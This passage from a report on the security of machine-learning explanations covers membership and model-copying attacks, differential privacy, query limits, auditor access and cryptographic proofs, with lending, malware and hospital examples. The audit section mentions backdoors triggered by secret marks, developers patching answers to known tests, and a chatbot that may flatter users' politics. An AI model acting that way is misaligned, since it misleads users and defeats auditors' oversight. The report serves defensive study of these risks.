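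The study tested 15 explanation methods on three image collections, with a membership attack that used only the explanations. The table shows the share of CIFAR-100 training images that the attack identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

| Explanation method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 11.8% | 0.06% |
| LIME | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| Saliency map | 18.8% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the image | 16.4% | 4.0% |
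| Anchors, which finds the parts of the image that are enough to fix the answer | 43.3% | 20.0% |

The paper reports that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, although the results in its table range from 54% to 100%. Anchors explanations still exposed a fifth of the training images, so a model owner would do better to choose another explanation method than to blur Anchors. The attacker in these tests already had some of the training images. In a test on CIFAR-10 where the attacker had none, the attack on unprotected LIME explanations found 4.6% of the training set's members, down from 10.3%, but the result for SHAP hardly changed.

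The study reports an average utility loss of at most 3.3% across the eight tests, out of 45, in which the explanations got worse. The largest single loss was 8.4%. The study counts an explanation as worse if it changes more when the picture changes slightly, so a blank explanation would score perfectly. Hardening made the saliency maps on CIFAR-100 98.7% less sensitive to small changes, which counts as an improvement but could mean that the maps barely depend on the picture any more. The study didn't test whether people could still use them.

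Noise also protects less if the service generates new noise for each request. An attacker can request the same explanation 100 times and average the answers, which removes about 90% of the noise. The service can store its first answer and repeat it, but the attacker can then submit slightly different inputs to get new noise.

Slightly altering a model's explanations has done almost nothing to prevent copying. In a test described by Oksuz and colleagues, it changed the accuracy of a stolen copy by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and by 0.65 on CIFAR-10. A copier learns from many explanations, so small errors in them probably cancel out. The random swaps that protected a malware detector from poisoning, described earlier, worked much better because they changed which features ranked highest, and the attacker relied on that ranking.

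Blurring can hurt an applicant more than an attacker. An applicant told to raise *a* to 1.6, when the true figure is 1.67, will do the work and be refused again. A lender can avoid this by giving less information but keeping it accurate, for example by suggesting one change instead of describing the effect of every feature.

### Differential privacy

A better attack may see through clipping and noise that defeated an older one. Differential privacy offers a guarantee against all attacks of a certain kind, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It requires that changing one person's record hardly affects how likely any result is. For any two datasets x and y that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a differentially private method M satisfies

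Pr(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(y) ∈ S).

The number ε (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, limits how much difference one record can make. A smaller ε means more privacy and usually more noise.

This limits membership inference. Let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that a particular person was in the data. If the attacker wrongly flags 1% of non-members, they can correctly flag at most e^ε × 1% of members. That is 1.1% when ε is 0.1 and 2.7% when ε is 1. When ε is 8, e^ε is nearly 3,000, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

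#### Who it protects

Suppose the lender chose its weights by hand and uses past records only to calculate the average applicant for its SHAP reports. It has 1,000 records, and *a* runs from 0 to 10, so changing one record moves the average of *a* by at most 0.01. With ε at 1, adding random noise of about that size to the average is enough to protect the records. The noisy average might be 2.01 instead of 2. The applicant with a = 1 would then get a SHAP value of 3 × (1 − 2.01) = −3.03 instead of −3, so protecting the past borrowers barely changes the explanation.

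Differential privacy hides the contribution of any one record in the dataset, so the noise doesn't protect the lender's rule or a new application. A rival can still copy the weights, and a stranger who finds the applicant's report can still recover the applicant's exact figure as described earlier: 2.01 + (−3.03)/3 = 1. The noise cancels out because every report uses the same average.

A stricter version, local differential privacy, requires any two inputs to produce almost the same range of outputs. Nguyen and colleagues based their random swaps on it. In principle it could protect the applicant too, but if ε is small, everyone gets nearly the same explanation whatever they submitted, so it can't tell an applicant much about their own case.

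If the owner trains a model with differential privacy, any explanation computed from that model alone inherits the guarantee. But many methods also use a separate set of records, often taken from the training data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) shows that these records need their own protection. In the *DeepLeak* tests, private training cut the attack's success on SHAP explanations of CIFAR-100 images from 11.8% to 0.06%. For ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing examples from a dataset, the attack's success fell only from 14.9% to 11.6%, probably because those examples were not protected.

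Patel and colleagues protect those extra records by adding noise at every step of fitting a LIME-style explanation. Their bound on the resulting error shrinks as the number of records grows and rises as ε falls. Each explanation uses some of the privacy budget, so ten explanations with ε at 0.1 can add up to an ε of 1. To use less of it, the method starts from earlier, already private explanations of similar cases and adjusts them.

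#### What it costs

Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, trained private random forests on four datasets, including census incomes and credit-card defaults, with ε between 0.001 and 1 (lower values give stronger privacy). When ε was below 0.01, both accuracy and the share of cases for which the explanation's conditions and prediction both held fell. At 0.1 and above, the explanations came close to those of ordinary forests. A strong membership attack did no better than chance against the private forests.

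The attack also failed against the ordinary forests on three of the four datasets, so this is weaker evidence of strong privacy for little sacrifice than it seems. These forests choose their questions at random, so they learn little about anyone. They may not have learned much about incomes either, since the census forests were about 75–76% accurate, roughly what predicting $50,000 or less for everyone would achieve.

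The private forests' explanations used different thresholds from those of the ordinary ones. In the paper's worked example, a bank predicts that a customer called Carol won't default because she is female, has paid on time for three months and had a bill below $434.50 two months ago. A private forest might give another figure for the bill. The shifts were about equally large at every value of ε, which suggests that they came mainly from the random way of building the trees and not from the privacy noise. For Carol, it would be confusing either way. (An auditor would be more interested in the first reason.)

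Neural networks lose more performance under differentially private training. The *DeepLeak* image models lost 2.5% to 10%, even with ε between 8 and 10. The training lowered the measured leakage for most explanation methods, but the formal guarantee at those settings is too weak to rely on against a better attack.

#### Private counterfactuals and copying

Differential privacy can make a model harder to copy as a side effect, though it doesn't guarantee that protection. In *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) trained one network to produce counterfactuals for another. They clipped the updates and added noise during training so that the counterfactuals would resemble the training records less. An attacker with no data then tried to copy the network being explained by sending random queries.

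On credit records, copies trained on ordinary counterfactuals agreed with the original model in 83–87% of cases after 50 to 200 queries. With private counterfactuals, agreement fell to 60–75%, about the same as with no counterfactuals. On housing data, copies trained on private counterfactuals often seemed to match the original less well than copies trained without any.

Ezzeddine and colleagues acknowledge that privacy reduces the quality of the counterfactuals but consider the loss acceptable. Refused applicants might disagree, because they, like someone copying the model, want to know where the decision boundary is. The result also applies to counterfactuals from a noisy generator. If a lender trained a linear rule privately and then released the exact closest counterfactual, one refusal letter would still reveal the entire rule.

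### Changing the service

A limit on queries per account forces an attacker to open more accounts, but it helps less when each explanation reveals more. If the limit is 1,000, an older attack that needed 20 million queries to copy an image model would take 20,000 accounts. With gradient explanations, 2.5 million queries were enough, which would take 2,500 accounts. Rebuilding a forest of fifty trees from exact counterfactuals took 148 queries on average, which an attacker could make from a single account.

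How hard it is to open another account matters just as much. Opening extra accounts is hard with a lender that checks identity documents but easy on a website that accepts any email address. Owners can also monitor queries for suspicious patterns, as the PRADA system does, but Oksuz and colleagues warn that an attack needing only a few queries can look like ordinary use.

Some defences protect only the prediction. MemGuard, for example, alters a model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks but leaves its explanations unchanged. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack by Liu and colleagues described earlier, using LIME, SHAP and two other methods, still had an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard. They attribute this to the unprotected explanations. That may be only part of the reason, since on CIFAR-100 the same attack did almost as well without explanations when there was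 no defence. Even so, an owner who tests each output separately can miss an attack that combines several outputs.

Controls on the service can't recall a report once it has been sent. To protect the person it describes, the owner has to encrypt stored reports, restrict and log access to them, and delete them when nobody needs them. Reports should also leave out the person's data unless the reader needs it. None of these measures stops an attacker who computes explanations from a surrogate model.

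### Changing the recipient

A model's owner can give each audience a different explanation, because a report detailed enough for an auditor would tell cheats too much. Someone refused a loan needs to know why and what would change the result. The public needs to know which features the lender uses and how often the model is wrong about different groups. An auditor looking for hidden discrimination needs much more, possibly including the weights, the training data and the defences.

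#### How much an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't audit a model properly just by sending it queries. There are too many possible inputs to test them all, so an auditor has to guess which ones matter and will probably miss a backdoor that only a secret mark triggers. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

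An auditor with access to the model's internals can follow gradients to find failures, and can retrain the model slightly to check whether dangerous abilities remain. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users' politics. Queries can turn up cases of flattery but can't rule it out. Finding that the model's internal signals don't record whether a user is conservative or liberal would be much better evidence that the chatbot treats both alike.

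An auditor who can read the lender's weights would also immediately see the hidden district penalty described earlier, which LIME and SHAP can miss.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to the code, training data, documentation and results of internal tests. These can reveal problems that the weights don't, such as an unrepresentative set of past borrowers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence about how the system behaves, works for every type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since query access can be necessary without being enough. But evidence from queries is reliable only to the extent that auditors can be sure they are querying the same model that is deployed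 to customers.

#### Letting auditors in without losing the model

An auditor with a copy of the weights could leak them, and everyone would then have them. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this risk:

- The auditor runs tests through a special interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The auditor can develop the tests on a mock version of the model first.
- The auditor works at the developer's offices. Nuclear inspectors do something similar, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.
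- Contracts and laws punish leaks and conflicts of interest, as they do for financial auditors.

The interface is hard to design because its outputs can reveal the model's weights. For example, if it returns the product of a weight and a signal inside the model, an auditor who knows that the signal was 2 and the product was 6 can work out that the weight is 3. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process for settling disputes over particular requests.

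They think these safeguards could make auditors no riskier than employees, who already know the secrets and whom competitors regularly try to hire. That seems plausible, but they give no figures on leaks from either group. Their comparison also assumes that auditors face penalties as serious as those for employees, which may require new laws.

#### Proving that an explanation is genuine

An applicant who can't inspect the lender's model needs another way to know that an explanation came from the real one. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses two cryptographic tools to let the applicant check this without seeing the model's weights. The lender first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then provides a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation was correctly calculated from those weights and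 reveals nothing else about them.

1. The lender publishes a commitment to its weights.
2. The applicant sends their data and a random number.
3. The lender returns the decision, a LIME explanation and a proof that it computed the explanation correctly from the committed weights.
4. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

LIME tests the model on random variations of the applicant's record, and a dishonest lender could pick variations that make it look good. To prevent this, the system combines a random number from the applicant with one that the lender committed to earlier, so neither can control which variations are used.

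Producing a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took 0.12 seconds. Each proof was about 13 kilobytes. A version that explains the nearest point on the decision boundary took nearly five minutes per proof. These times are for tiny models, with two layers of 16 units, on a powerful server. A lender that makes a few hundred decisions a day could manage these times, but the results don't show that the method would work for a large neural network.

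The proof doesn't hide anything the explanation reveals. If a LIME explanation exposes a threshold, the same explanation with a proof exposes it too, and someone copying the model can be sure it's right.

The scheme stops a lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from swapping the model after an audit. But Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could train a single model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations. The lender could then commit to that model and issue valid proofs.

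Catching this requires a proof about the training as well. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops one for XGBoost, a popular way of building models from many decision trees. With it, an owner can prove that a model came from running the standard training procedure on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. A lender then couldn't secretly train the model to fool LIME, but it could still train on a biased record of past decisions, so somebody would have to inspect the data too.

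### Changing the model

If cheating costs more than it's worth, the owner can publish the rule. In the earlier example, where the loan was worth 2 and faking a point cost 1, publishing a cut-off of 10 let in everyone with an honest score above 8. If honest scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the people let in with honest scores between 8 and 10 make up 10% of all applicants.

Suppose the lender stops accepting payslips and gets income figures from the tax office, which raises the cost of faking a point to 10. Now only people with true scores between 9.8 and 10 can profit from cheating, so the lender wrongly accepts 1% of applicants. It can publish the cut-off at 10 and tolerate that error. Qualified applicants no longer have to inflate their scores, as they did when the lender raised the cut-off to 12.

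The lender should look for features that applicants can improve honestly but can't easily fake. A year of on-time payments, confirmed by another bank, is a good example if paying on time makes people better borrowers. Age and birthplace are also hard to fake, but a refused applicant can't change them, and using them may be illegal. When a useful feature is only moderately hard to fake, the lender can use the robust method tested in Kenya to give it a smaller weight instead of dropping it.

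For malware, the equivalent is to look for behaviour that the program needs in order to do harm. Ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, so its author can't easily remove that step. But they can rename functions or add harmless-looking code with almost no effort.

Publishing the rule makes copying trivial, so it doesn't suit an owner who sells access to the model. It also makes leaked SHAP reports easier to reverse, so a lender that publishes its rule should keep full SHAP reports out of its letters.

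### Three worked decisions

| | Credit score | Malware detector | Hospital diagnostic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | Accurate lending decisions, applicants' data | The ability to catch new malware | Patients' records |
| Main attacker | Applicants who game the rule | Malware authors | Someone who wants a patient's diagnosis |
| Acquisition path | Their own refusal letters, or other people's | A surrogate detector, or the service itself | A leaked report, or an insider |
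| Suitable disclosure | The rule to everyone, short reasons to applicants | Evidence for an alarm to the customer, full reports to trusted analysts | Full explanations to doctors, the model to auditors on site |

#### A credit score

The lender whose rule uses three features should assume that the rule will become known. Four well-chosen refusal letters are enough to recover the rule, even if each suggests changing only one feature, and applicants can compare letters online.

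The lender should spend its effort on verifying *a*, *b* and *c*, and then publish the rule. If it can't verify one of them, it should reduce that feature's weight before publishing. A refusal letter can then tell the applicant to raise *a* by two thirds. Anyone else who finds the letter learns that the applicant was 2 points short, but not the applicant's income or debts. The applicant can log in to see the rest of their file.

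A lender whose complicated model uses a hundred features has more reason to keep the model private, because its letters to applicants would reveal only a small part of it and no applicant could follow the full calculation. The lender should give the regulator access to the model and, if the model is small enough, attach proofs to its explanations. It should avoid running an open website that returns a counterfactual for any invented application, because that would help a rival copy the model.

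#### A malware detector

The company that makes the detector can't keep explanations away from malware authors, because they can train their own detector on public files and explain that one instead. The company's main defences therefore have to be in the model and its training. The model should not rely on a few features that are easy to change, and the company should check files from the public before training on them.

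Still, the company has no reason to make the attack easier. A public upload page should return a verdict and perhaps the type of malware, without SHAP values for thousands of features. A customer whose program sets off an alarm needs the evidence against that program, but not a list of the features that make files look harmless, which a poisoner would use. The company can give full reports to analysts it has vetted, with random swaps in the ranking if it worries about leaks.

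Developers of harmless programs will sometimes need to contest a false alarm. Someone at the antivirus company can review the file and tell the developer what to change. This is slower than an automatic explanation, but a malware author who asked for a review would risk exposing the malware.

#### A hospital diagnostic model

Most patients want a correct diagnosis and have no reason to fool a diagnostic model, so the case for hiding its reasoning from doctors is weak. A doctor who can see that the model relied on a smudge on the X-ray may prevent a mistake. Hospitals should give doctors detailed explanations and store them as securely as the rest of a patient's file.

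It should avoid methods that explain a diagnosis by showing other patients' records, because even private training may not protect those patients.

Whether to train a model with differential privacy depends on who will have access to it. Suppose a hospital uses a model to test for a disease, and private training lowers the share of cases it catches from 90% to 87%. For every 100 patients with the disease, three more go undiagnosed. If only the hospital's own doctors can query the model, access controls can provide much of the protection without the additional missed diagnoses. If the hospital wants to publish the weights or send them to other hospitals, it can no longer control who attacks the model, so private training is much easier to justify.

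An auditor can examine the model and its training data at the hospital. The public should get error rates for different groups of patients, with very small groups combined so that the figures don't identify individuals.
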